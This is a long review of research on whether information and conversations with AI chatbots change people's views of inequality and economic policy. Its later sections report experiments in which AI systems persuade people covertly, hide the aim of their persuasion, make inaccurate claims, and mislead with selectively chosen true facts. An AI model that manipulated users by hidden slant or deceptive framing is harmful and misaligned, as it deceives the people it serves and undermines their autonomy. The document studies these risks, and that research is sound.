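Chatbots can change how legitimate inequality seems only if what people hear about it changes what they find fair. Social scientists were testing whether it does long before chatbots existed. In some experiments, they told randomly chosen people how large income gaps are, or how few poor children become rich. Other researchers studied slower influences, such as television, schoolbooks and censorship.

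### Merit, mobility and rank

Much of this research concerns people's beliefs about whether success reflects merit, whether people can rise, and where they themselves rank by income.

Beliefs about merit have the clearest effect on what people call fair. The OECD's *How does inequality shape the demand for redistribution?* describes an experiment in 60 countries in which people could change the real pay of two workers. They were more reluctant to narrow the gap when it reflected performance rather than luck. IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, concludes that both rich and poor people are more willing to redistribute when they think the poor deserve help, although most of the evidence comes from the United States and other Western countries.

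Believing that anyone might rise to the top can make a large income gap more acceptable to people, but it doesn't fully excuse the gap. In a 2020 OECD survey, some people thought that fewer than 20 in 100 of the poorest children stay at the bottom. Within this group, 51 percent of those who thought the richest tenth received less than a fifth of all income wanted more redistribution, compared with 68 percent of those who put that share at four-fifths or more.

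Most people think their income is close to the middle. In Buenos Aires, more than half of respondents overestimated their income rank and 30 percent underestimated it. A poor person who believes her income is average may not realise how much she would gain from redistribution.

Alesina, Stantcheva and Teso surveyed more than 12,000 people in France, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States for *Intergenerational Mobility and Preferences for Redistribution* (2018). People with lower incomes and people without a degree were more optimistic that children born poor could rise. But people with high incomes or a degree were more likely to say that the rich had worked harder and that the poor had not tried hard enough, even after the researchers accounted for political views. So a chatbot that told poor people they could rise would be repeating something many of them already believe.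 It might have more trouble convincing them that the rich had earned their position.

### A large dose of facts about inequality

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) tested information that they expected to change people's minds. About 4,000 Americans took part online in 2011 and 2012. Half entered their income and saw what share of households earned more, and what they would be earning if growth since 1980 had raised all incomes equally. A chart showed that the economy had grown faster in periods with high top tax rates, and another slide showed that the estate tax, a tax on inheritances, affects only the largest 0.1 percent of estates. The comparison group received none of this information.

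| Opinion | Comparison group | After the information |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | 39% |
| The rich deserve their income | 18% | 13% |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | 79% |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69% | 72% |
| The estate tax should rise | 17% | 53% |
| The government can usually be trusted | 16% | 13% |

The question about whether the rich deserve their income comes closest to measuring perceived legitimacy. The share of people who believed the rich deserve it fell by 5 percentage points. Kuziemko and colleagues treat this change as small because it is only about a sixth of the difference between liberals and conservatives. But so few people held this belief to begin with that the share fell by more than a quarter.

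Views on the estate tax changed so much because many people had wrongly believed that most families pay it. In a later experiment, four neutral sentences about who pays the tax raised the share of people who wanted a higher estate tax from 21 to 32 percent. A version with a picture of a mansion and a line about levelling the playing field raised that share to 50 percent. Neither version reliably changed the share who thought the rich deserved their income. So people can change their minds about a tax and still hold the same view of whether inequality is fair.

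Trust in government can have a similar effect. The researchers asked another group questions that reminded them of lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. The questions made them less supportive of food stamps and public housing, but did not significantly change how serious they thought inequality and poverty were.

The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. The study also has limited evidence about how long the changes lasted. Among the 145 people who answered again a month later, 58 percent of the effect on support for the estate tax remained. This group had not become more concerned about inequality in the first place, so their answers do not show whether concern lasts.

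### Learning that few people rise

Alesina and colleagues also ran an experiment in which some respondents watched two short animations explaining that children born poor rarely become rich and that children born rich rarely become poor. Viewers' estimates of the share of the poorest children who stay at the bottom rose by about 10 percentage points. When the researchers surveyed 815 of the American respondents again a week later, about three-fifths of the change remained.

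Beliefs about fairness moved much less. The share who agreed that "everybody has a chance to make it and be economically successful" fell by only 3 points. On average, the animations had no significant effect on support for redistribution, but this average hides a difference between left and right:

| Change after watching the animations | Left-wing | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated number of the poorest children, out of 100, who stay at the bottom | +10 | +11 |
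| Agreement that everybody has a chance | −1 point | −4.5 points |
| Belief that unequal opportunity is a very serious problem | +10 points | +2 points |
| Support for redistribution, on a combined index | Rose slightly | No clear change |

People on the right became somewhat less likely to think that everybody has a chance, but did not want the government to do more about it. They also became more doubtful that the government had the tools to help. People on the left wanted more action, although their agreement that everybody has a chance hardly changed. The difference between the two groups on that question could be due to random variation. A researcher who asked only about policy would have concluded that the animations affected only the left.

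The animations worked even where they were misleading. Europeans already overestimated how likely poor children were to stay poor, and the researchers acknowledge that the message may have moved some of them further from the truth. The message was also pessimistic throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to the claim that mobility is high, which a defender of inequality would make. *Movin' on up?* (Barton and Pan, 2022) reports an American experiment in which information about mobility did not affect support for six policies meant to increase it.

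### What poor people do when they learn their rank

Telling people their true position in the income ranking could be a simple way to make the disadvantaged question inequality. When people in Buenos Aires and Sweden learned their position, their views on redistribution moved in line with their own interests. In Buenos Aires, those who learned they were poorer than they had thought became more supportive. In Sweden, where most people think they are poorer than they are, those who learned they were richer than they had thought became less supportive.

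But a poor person who learns her rank can become less worried about inequality. The OECD describes a study by Hoy and Mager in which this happened in most of the countries they examined. They suggest that people use their own income as a benchmark for others. Suppose a cleaner thinks that half the country is poorer than she is, then learns that only a tenth is. She is closer to the bottom than she believed, but far fewer people than she thought live on less than she does, so the country may seem less unfair to her.

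*(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization* (Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom, 2024) reviews 59 studies that gave people accurate information and measured their support for redistribution. Information about people's own economic rank was more likely than other topics to widen disagreement between groups, often because the rich and the poor each moved towards the position that served their own interests. A chatbot that knew a user's income could easily provide this information, which has to be specific to the person. But it would not necessarily make inequality seem more legitimate to the poor.

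### The results of many experiments together

The gap between concern about inequality and support for redistribution appears across many studies. *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution* (Ciani, Fréget and Manfredi, 2021) combined 84 tests of the effects of information from 36 studies. Information about inequality had a sizeable effect on people's perceptions and concerns, but only a small effect on how much redistribution they wanted. According to the OECD's account, when concern rose by one standard deviation, support for redistribution rose by less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

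Marino and colleagues counted 185 effects of information on support for redistribution. Of these, 42 were statistically significant increases, 26 were significant decreases, and the other 63 percent were not significant. Such a count can understate the effect of information, because small studies can miss real effects. People usually understood what they read, though. Researchers checked whether 32 of the pieces of information made people's beliefs about the facts more accurate, and 31 of the 32 did.

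Larger studies can also find small effects. In *Political Polarization, Wage Inequality and Preferences for Redistribution*, Hoy, Page and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with more than 9,000 people in six rich countries. Some learned how much more chief executives earn than average workers, and others learned the ratio between wages near the top and near the bottom. On average, neither fact changed support for redistribution much. Only people on the far right became much more supportive. The type of gap may matter too. In the American experiment in *Mind the income gaps*, people who had underestimated income gaps linked to gender, race and family background became more likely to support redistribution after learning the true figures.

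Most people expect information to have more effect than this. Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?*, surveyed 3,066 Germans, who on average saw only a 36 percent chance that information about inequality would leave support for redistribution unchanged. People may also overestimate how easily an AI could change such views, although reading a few facts is quite different from having a conversation.

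### When information makes inequality seem normal

In a 2018 experiment described by the OECD, the political scientist Kris-Stella Trump found that people who learned that income gaps were larger than they had thought also came to regard larger gaps as fair. Most of the researchers discussed here expected such news to make people object to inequality. Buchel and colleagues' surveys showed only that people who believe income gaps are larger also tend to regard larger gaps as fair, but Trump's experiment suggests that learning about inequality can itself make people accept more of it.

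This may not happen everywhere. In a similar experiment in Mexico, people who learned the true extent of inequality did not change their view of how much inequality there should be. The OECD notes that few experiments have asked people what level of inequality they prefer, so it is hard to say which result is typical. If Trump's result is typical, a chatbot could make inequality seem more legitimate just by accurately reporting how much there is.

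Comparisons with other places can have the opposite effect. In South Africa, researchers showed people that similar countries have less income inequality. This challenged their belief that inequality is inevitable and increased their support for redistribution. Some of them may have put up with inequality before without thinking it was fair.

Arguments about costs may also be more persuasive than arguments about benefits. The OECD describes an experiment in which people became less supportive of policies to reduce inequality after reading about their possible economic costs, while accurate information about the benefits had no effect. In another, people became less supportive of a minimum wage after reading about its effects on jobs and prices. If this holds generally, it would favour the owners of the insurance company, who could argue against a wealth tax without showing that they deserve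 their wealth.

### Years of television and schooling

People usually learn what is fair from more than a single page of statistics. Kim argues in *Entertaining Beliefs in Economic Mobility* that many Americans believe in upward mobility partly because they watch so much television in which ordinary people become rich or famous. Examples include *American Idol*, *MasterChef* and *Shark Tank*, which together draw tens of millions of viewers each season, according to Columbia Magazine's *How Reality TV Oversells the American Dream*.

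Kim used television ratings to show how widespread such programmes had become. In three national surveys, Kim found that people who watched more of these programmes believed more strongly in the American Dream, the idea that anyone can succeed through hard work. Heavy viewing was as strongly associated with this belief as having immigrant parents, according to Kim's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Let's just simulate economic mobility on TV* (2018). People who already believe in the American Dream may enjoy these programmes more, so Kim also ran experiments online and in the field. The experiments confirmed that watching them strengthens the belief, especially among Republicans.

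The experiments tested brief viewing, so the evidence that years of viewing have a larger effect comes from surveys. Kim also measured belief in mobility, not whether people thought existing fortunes were fair. But the two may be connected for low-status people, since Brandt and colleagues found that those who thought it was easy to get ahead saw the system as more legitimate.

School can change economic beliefs as well. Between 2004 and 2010, China introduced new high school textbooks, in different years in different provinces. In the 2017 paper *Curriculum and Ideology*, the economist Davide Cantoni and his colleagues used this timing to separate the effect of the textbooks from other changes. They surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new textbooks with those from the same provinces who had just missed them. Students who had used the new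 books thought better of China's system of government and were more sceptical of free markets, as the government had intended. The effect was still present after they had left high school.

These students had years of lessons, teachers who followed the same curriculum and exams that rewarded them for learning it. A chatbot has none of these advantages unless a school or an employer provides them. The students were also among the most successful in the country, so the study cannot show whether the textbooks would have persuaded people at the bottom. They also became more sceptical of markets, whereas someone defending private fortunes would want the opposite.

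Personal experience can also change how people explain inequality. Teach for America places graduates as teachers in schools in poor areas for two years. Niskanen Center's *How TV and service projects impact what Americans believe about inequality* describes research by Cecilia Mo and Katharine Conn comparing applicants who just made the programme's cutoff with those who just missed it. Those who got in attributed inequality more to how society is organised. The comparison comes close to a random experiment because the two groups' scores were almost the same. However, the people studied were mostly advantaged, and the teachers saw poor students' lives first-hand rather than only hearing about them.

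### Access without interest

Making information available is not enough if people don't look for it. In a 2019 paper, the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang reported an experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of the students free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half of the students offered access did not use it, and those who did spent almost no time on politically sensitive foreign news.

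Other students received the same access along with a few months of encouragement, including paid quizzes that they could answer by reading foreign news. Many kept reading it after the payments stopped. They learned more about events that the Chinese media had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about China's economy. Free access alone had changed little because the students did not at first expect uncensored news to be worth reading.

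This supports the view that getting people to see information is a serious obstacle to persuasion, but suggests that a temporary push can overcome it. The same would apply to people who want to question inequality. The claims handler could ask a chatbot for the case against her employer's pay policy, but she might never do it unless a colleague or a union suggested it. Chen and Yang's participants were students at elite universities, and people with less time or education might need more encouragement.

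### Why people in unequal countries believe more in merit

In *The Paradox of Inequality* (2021), the sociologist Jonathan Mijs used 25 years of international surveys and found that people in more unequal countries were more likely to attribute success to merit, and gave less importance to family wealth and connections. If information about inequality made people reject it, those who live with the most inequality might be expected to doubt merit the most.

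Mijs suggests that rich and poor people in unequal societies live more separate lives, so neither group sees how much the other's circumstances differ from its own. Inequality might therefore keep people from seeing evidence that success doesn't depend on merit. But the correlation cannot show that information, or a lack of it, caused the belief. Causation could run the other way, because voters who believe in merit may choose low taxes, which would make their country more unequal. A country's history could also shape both its beliefs and its tax system, or people may be motivated to defend the inequality they live with. Mijs did not measure what respondents had read or heard, so his surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

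Alesina and colleagues found a similar puzzle within the United States. People were more optimistic about mobility in states where children born poor were less likely to become rich, with a correlation of −0.3 between belief and reality. Separation between rich and poor does not seem to explain this, since Americans were less optimistic in areas where the two groups lived further apart, perhaps because they rarely saw anyone climb out of poverty. They were more optimistic where racial segregation was greater, which the researchers think could reflect system justification or people comparing themselves with their own racial group.

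### Whether longer exposure works better

The effects of single messages often fade. Kuziemko and colleagues cite a study in which even a weekend with experts on crime and prisons had no remaining effect on British participants ten months later. They also cite evidence that television campaign ads persuade people in the week they air but have little effect afterwards. The changes in the Chinese students' views lasted much longer, both after years of new textbooks and after months of reading foreign news.

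Longer exposure therefore probably does more to change broad beliefs about how an economy works, but these studies differ in too many other ways to prove it. The textbooks came with exams, the foreign news was new to its readers, and none of the researchers compared people who received a message once with people who received it repeatedly. People could also get bored with more of the same television programme or chatbot.

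A single message can change people's minds when they are badly wrong about one simple fact, as with the estate tax. Estimates of mobility and concern about inequality are also fairly easy to change, but support for most redistributive policies is harder to shift. Beliefs about who deserves what seem to be somewhere in between, though few experiments have measured them directly, and even fewer have done so among the poor. Whether the owners of an AI company deserve their fortune depends on how they made it, what they owe to others and what the alternatives are, so correcting one mistake is unlikely to settle the question for the claims handler. She would need to hear a broader argument, probably more than once.

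## What AI conversations do to political and economic beliefs in experiments

In experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with an AI moves political opinions by roughly 10 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly all of this research is about policies, so it is only indirect evidence about whether AI can make inequality seem legitimate.

Most of the experiments share one design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it to test 19 LLMs on 707 political issues, with 76,977 adults in the UK:

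1. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing.
2. A computer decided at random whether the participant would talk with an AI that had instructions to argue for the statement, or join a comparison group that had no such conversation.
3. People in the first group had between 2 and 10 exchanges with the AI. They stayed for 9 minutes on average, although they would have received the same payment for leaving after two exchanges.
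4. Everyone rated the statement again.

The two groups' average final ratings differed by about 9 points. People were randomly assigned to talk with the AI or not, so the groups should otherwise be alike. The researchers call these points "percentage points", but they measure the difference in average ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

Some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of talking with it. Conversations were more persuasive than messages, by 41 percent with GPT-4o and 52 percent with GPT-4.5.

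### What makes an AI more persuasive

In these experiments, a model's persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained it and what they told it to do than on its size or its use of personal information. Many people have worried that ever larger models will become irresistible, or that an AI will find the arguments each person is most vulnerable to.

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
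| Ten times more computing power in the original training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, in open-source models | 2.3 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the AI information about the participant | 0.4 |

For the post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to teach a second AI system to predict which replies would change people's opinions most. The LLM then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the second system picked one. This raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Across the experiments, post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and the choice of instructions increased it by up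 to 27 percent. So neither a company defending its pay policy nor a trade union opposing it would need the biggest model to make its case.

The personal information included education, ideology and party, but not income. The experiments therefore don't show how people would respond if a chatbot told them where they rank by income, information that tends to shift the views of rich and poor people in opposite directions.

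Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies the researchers tried. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, by an average of 0.3 points per claim.

The AI also made more mistakes when it made more claims. Overall, 81 percent of its claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62 percent were, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the conversations the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, the effect was 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

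The mistakes do not seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A chatbot defending a large fortune might therefore be just as persuasive with true statements about investment and lower prices, as long as it made many of them.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

A 10-point effect is hard to judge without knowing how much a skilled person could change a stranger's views. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people on ten British policy questions. Participants did not know whether they were texting with a person or an AI.

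| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy questions themselves, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching did not reliably make them more persuasive. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated persuasive effect as large as the AI's average.

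The AI lost its lead and tied with the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Under the limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. The number of claims predicts persuasion very well across their experiments, but it can't be the whole explanation. Coached debaters made four or five claims per conversation and were as persuasive as an AI that made 12, so each of their claims must have been more persuasive on average.

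Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt the other side had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

The experiment may exaggerate the AI's advantage over people in real campaigns. The debaters could not paste in prepared answers, and they did not know the people they texted. A colleague the claims handler has known for years might persuade her more than a champion debater or a chatbot would.

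### How much of the change remains

In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, 2,782 participants answered the same questions again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

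An effect that lasts for months is unlikely to come only from participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted, but it is small. If one in ten people had one such conversation, average opinion several months later would differ by only about 0.2 points. People who use chatbots every day could hear the same argument many times, and these experiments do not show whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

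### Wages and welfare

Pay is the economic issue with the clearest results. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven of the most capable models of 2025 on 19,145 Americans. Half of the research was about raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and half was about cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants.

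In the first experiment, AIs argued against the higher minimum wage to participants who mostly supported it. The share of participants who opposed it rose by 13.6 percentage points. A 30-second campaign advertisement raised that share by an estimated 5.9 points. The estimate comes from an earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, because a technical fault showed a blank page to people who should have seen the advertisement. On immigration, where the advertisement did play, the AIs also had a larger effect, 20.3 points compared with the advertisement's 13.5.

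The second experiment tested both directions. Each AI argued against whatever the participant believed at the start.

| Model | Minimum wage, both directions combined | Arguing for a policy, both issues | Arguing against a policy, both issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 13.6 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 10.7 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

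All four models changed more minds when they argued for the left-leaning policies than when they argued against them. The models may make the left's case better, or, because different people heard each case, opponents of these policies may have been easier to move than supporters. Either way, the results give no reason to think that AI is better at persuading people to oppose higher wages than to support them.

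These are changes in support for a policy. Someone who turned against a $15 minimum wage may have decided only that it would make small businesses cut jobs, not that low pay is fair.

Chen and colleagues also found that telling a model to use information does not always make it more persuasive. The same instruction that had worked so well in 2025 made Claude and Grok more persuasive, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. GPT-5 may have done better without the instruction because it then urged people to take specific steps, such as calling a representative. Conversations with more of these appeals changed opinions more, but the researchers did not vary the appeals at random, so something else about those conversations may explain the link.

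### From opinions to petitions

People who accept an unfair arrangement out of resignation can challenge it without changing their opinions, but they need a reason to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI can supply one. In two experiments with 14,779 people in the UK, an AI tried to persuade participants to sign a real petition and was instructed not to reveal that aim. Signing required entering a name and email address on a separate website.

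Participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling. Several petitions were about the disadvantaged. One called for an end to the two-child limit, which restricts benefits for larger families, and the second experiment included one from the Equality Trust on reducing economic inequality in the UK. The main results combine the Equality Trust petition with seven others, so they do not show the effect on that petition alone.

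The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that could draw on all the others. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and behaviour mainly among those who already had.

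A chatbot might therefore get the claims handler to sign a letter about her pay cut without changing her view of whether the cut was fair. It could also discourage her from signing while leaving her just as convinced that the company had wronged her. She would then be more acquiescent, but would not see the cut as more legitimate. However, Hackenburg and colleagues tested only encouragement, and talking people out of acting may be easier or harder.

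### When the AI has to tell the truth

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. Each of the 3,996 American participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft. An AI then argued for or against it. The table shows how far belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100.

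| Model | When the AI argued for the theory | When the AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the AI wasn't told to be accurate, it was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them, even though around nine in ten of the theories were false. Telling it to be accurate cut its ability to spread them by roughly two-thirds and barely affected its ability to counter them. GPT-5.2, a newer model, mostly argued against the theory whatever its instructions, even without being told to be accurate, and belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince.

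The accuracy instruction worked partly because GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of conversations. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory once it began to set out the facts. In the rest, it still had 64 percent of the standard model's effect, which it achieved by selecting true facts and leaving out context so that they suggested a false conclusion.

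This makes an accuracy rule look less useful against one-sided arguments about wealth. The rule would stop a chatbot from claiming that most families pay estate tax, but the chatbot could still tell the claims handler, correctly, that the owners risked their savings and that prices fell, while leaving out that the staff had no say in how the company divided the gains. A model also couldn't check whether the owners deserve their fortune, because that isn't a factual claim.

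People in the experiment who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory also received a correction afterwards, which the claims handler is unlikely to get. In a second conversation, they learned that the AI had misled them and which of its claims were false. In the experiment with the unguarded GPT-4o, their belief then fell to about 6 points below where it had started.

### Influence without open argument

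Users can recognise an AI that openly argues for a position and discount what it writes, but hidden persuasion gives them less warning. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2024), participants divided a budget among four areas of government, submitted their plan to a chatbot for feedback and then made a final decision. The chatbot was either neutral or had a hidden liberal or conservative slant. The neutral version refused to take sides on 76 percent of the questions in a political test, compared with 6 percent for the conservative version and none for the liberal one.

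In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), people's budgets and policy opinions moved toward the chatbot's slant, even when that slant went against their own party. Knowing about AI and noticing the slant each helped them resist only a little. The chatbots differed mainly in how they framed an issue, for example as a matter of security or of fairness.

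Wise and colleagues isolated this kind of framing in an experiment in which 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three used the same accurate facts, but one presented them as reasons to spend less and put the money into services such as schools and health care, another as reasons to spend more, and the third neutrally. Participants' preferences moved in the direction of the framing.

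About a third of conservatives instead hardened their position after talking with the chatbot that favoured cuts, as did more than half of liberals after talking with the one that favoured increases. The researchers describe the work as exploratory, and 178 of the 514 recruits did not finish or had conversations too short to count. But if the pattern holds, a chatbot that justified the owners' gains could make people who are already angry about them angrier.

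Framing may also affect moral beliefs, which are closer to perceived legitimacy than a budget is. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots. One judged actions by moral rules, and the other by whether they produced the most well-being overall. In the first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the chatbots. Participants' judgements moved toward their chatbot's outlook, and most of the difference between the groups remained two weeks later. In a second experiment, the change carried over to how people evaluated contested social policies.

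Such a change could affect how people judge inequality. Someone who has learned to judge everything by total well-being may accept a huge fortune if it makes society richer, while someone who thinks in terms of rules may ask whether the owners broke any. However, the follow-up in the first experiment reused the 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot, so some participants may have remembered their answers without changing how they think about right and wrong in general.

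*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements did so by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations, without participants realising that it was trying to persuade them. Two weeks later the effects were larger. However, the experiment had only 53 participants, and changes in opinion faded over time in the much bigger political experiments, so this result needs a larger test before anyone relies on it. Participants' views on punishment did not change, so even large shifts in what people call wrong may not affect what they want done about it.

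### Whether poorer people respond differently

These experiments provide little evidence about the people who lose from inequality, because none of their headline results separates poor participants from rich ones. In the petition experiments, the overall effect stayed about the same after the researchers adjusted for income and education, but it could still have differed between income groups. Fisher and colleagues also found that adding demographic characteristics to their analysis made no significant difference.

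Education has at most a small effect on how easily AI persuades people. In the conspiracy experiments, more educated people were slightly harder to persuade in either direction. Attitudes toward AI mattered more. People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, while those who used it often changed them less. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The AI's lead held in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups they examined.

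So AI can probably persuade disadvantaged people, but it is hard to predict how they would respond to a defence of inequality in particular. If system justification theorists are right, people who feel powerless should welcome it. If self-interest matters more, someone who has just lost a fifth of her pay should resist it more than a survey participant with nothing at stake.

### An experiment on accepting defeat

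A direct test would have disadvantaged people talk with an AI about inequality and then measure whether they came to see it as more legitimate. None of the experiments above did this. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but it is about people who lose a vote.

The researchers asked 181 Americans to vote on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. Whatever they chose, the system told them that the majority had voted the other way. Before seeing the result, about half explored a display of other participants. An AI had interviewed those participants about their lives and work, predicted how strongly each would support the proposal, and selected interview excerpts that the voters could read and listen to.

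People who saw the display trusted the outcomes more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and said they understood the decisions better. They may also have been more willing to abide by them, though that result is less certain. Their support for the policies barely changed. They seem to have kept disagreeing with the decisions while seeing them as more legitimate. An experiment that measured only policy opinions would not detect this change.

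The finding is about the legitimacy of a procedure, not of a distribution of wealth. Participants lost a simulated vote rather than income, and the researchers did not select them for being poor. The test of the display was also weak, because the comparison group saw only the result and a brief explanation, and almost any additional information might have increased their trust.

Even so, an employer could use a similar method. The insurance company might ask its staff to vote on how to share the savings from AI, then play the claims handler recordings of colleagues who sided with the owners. She might accept the result as fair and still want a bigger share. In the experiment, the researchers chose people for the display so that their average view matched a result fixed in advance, and participants trusted the outcome more anyway.

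## Whether AI persuasion works outside experiments

In most experiments so far, researchers chose a topic and paid people to discuss it with an AI. In ordinary life, people choose what to ask a chatbot, and few want it to challenge their politics. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI can change minds but calls this the "easy" part. Simon thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and shifting a view they already hold is harder still.

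Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants sign up to pay attention and treat the AI as a trusted source, and their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their views very strongly. Neither sceptic disputes the results. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity, and both sceptics cite it as evidence of what AI can do once it has someone's attention.

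### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the sceptics' argument in a field experiment with 3,160 people. Kalla randomly assigned each of them to one of three groups:

- One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view of it, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
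- Another group used an ordinary, unmodified chatbot.
- The remaining group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| Kind of persuasion | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on a yes-or-no question about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The overt conversation had more than ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. If the three groups were about equal in size, the stealth effect is also hard to distinguish from zero. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk persuasive AI poses to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into overtly persuasive conversations.

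The participants do not seem to have been unusually hard to persuade. An effect of 0.36 standard deviations would be about 11 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 30, close to the effect of overt conversations in earlier experiments.

For extreme inequality, the most worrying persuader is probably the owner of a popular chatbot, who already has an audience. Kalla's stealth group comes close to that situation. Its members used the chatbot for two months without being warned, and their opinions hardly moved. But the experiment was about one policy, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people would come to see inequality as legitimate.

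### Why the open conversation did so much more

Timing probably explains part of the difference, because the overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use and its effect had less time to fade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. If the same share of Kalla's 0.36 standard deviations remained, about 0.13 to 0.15 would be left, still roughly four times the stealth effect.

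A stealth chatbot also has fewer chances to argue, because it has to wait for the user to bring up the subject. Over eight weeks, the claims handler might ask for recipes and help with a cover letter, and mention the minimum wage once or not at all. If she did mention it, she would want her own question answered, and the chatbot could add only a limited amount of argument without her noticing. An AI that argues openly can spend the whole conversation on the policy and make many more of the factual claims that seem to make AI persuasive.

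However, an average of 0.034 could arise in very different ways. If only one user in ten ever raised the policy, and those users moved by 0.34 standard deviations, stealth persuasion would be about as powerful as an open argument but would rarely have an opportunity to work. The average would be the same if every user raised the policy and moved by 0.034 standard deviations, but then stealth persuasion would have almost no effect even when the policy came up.

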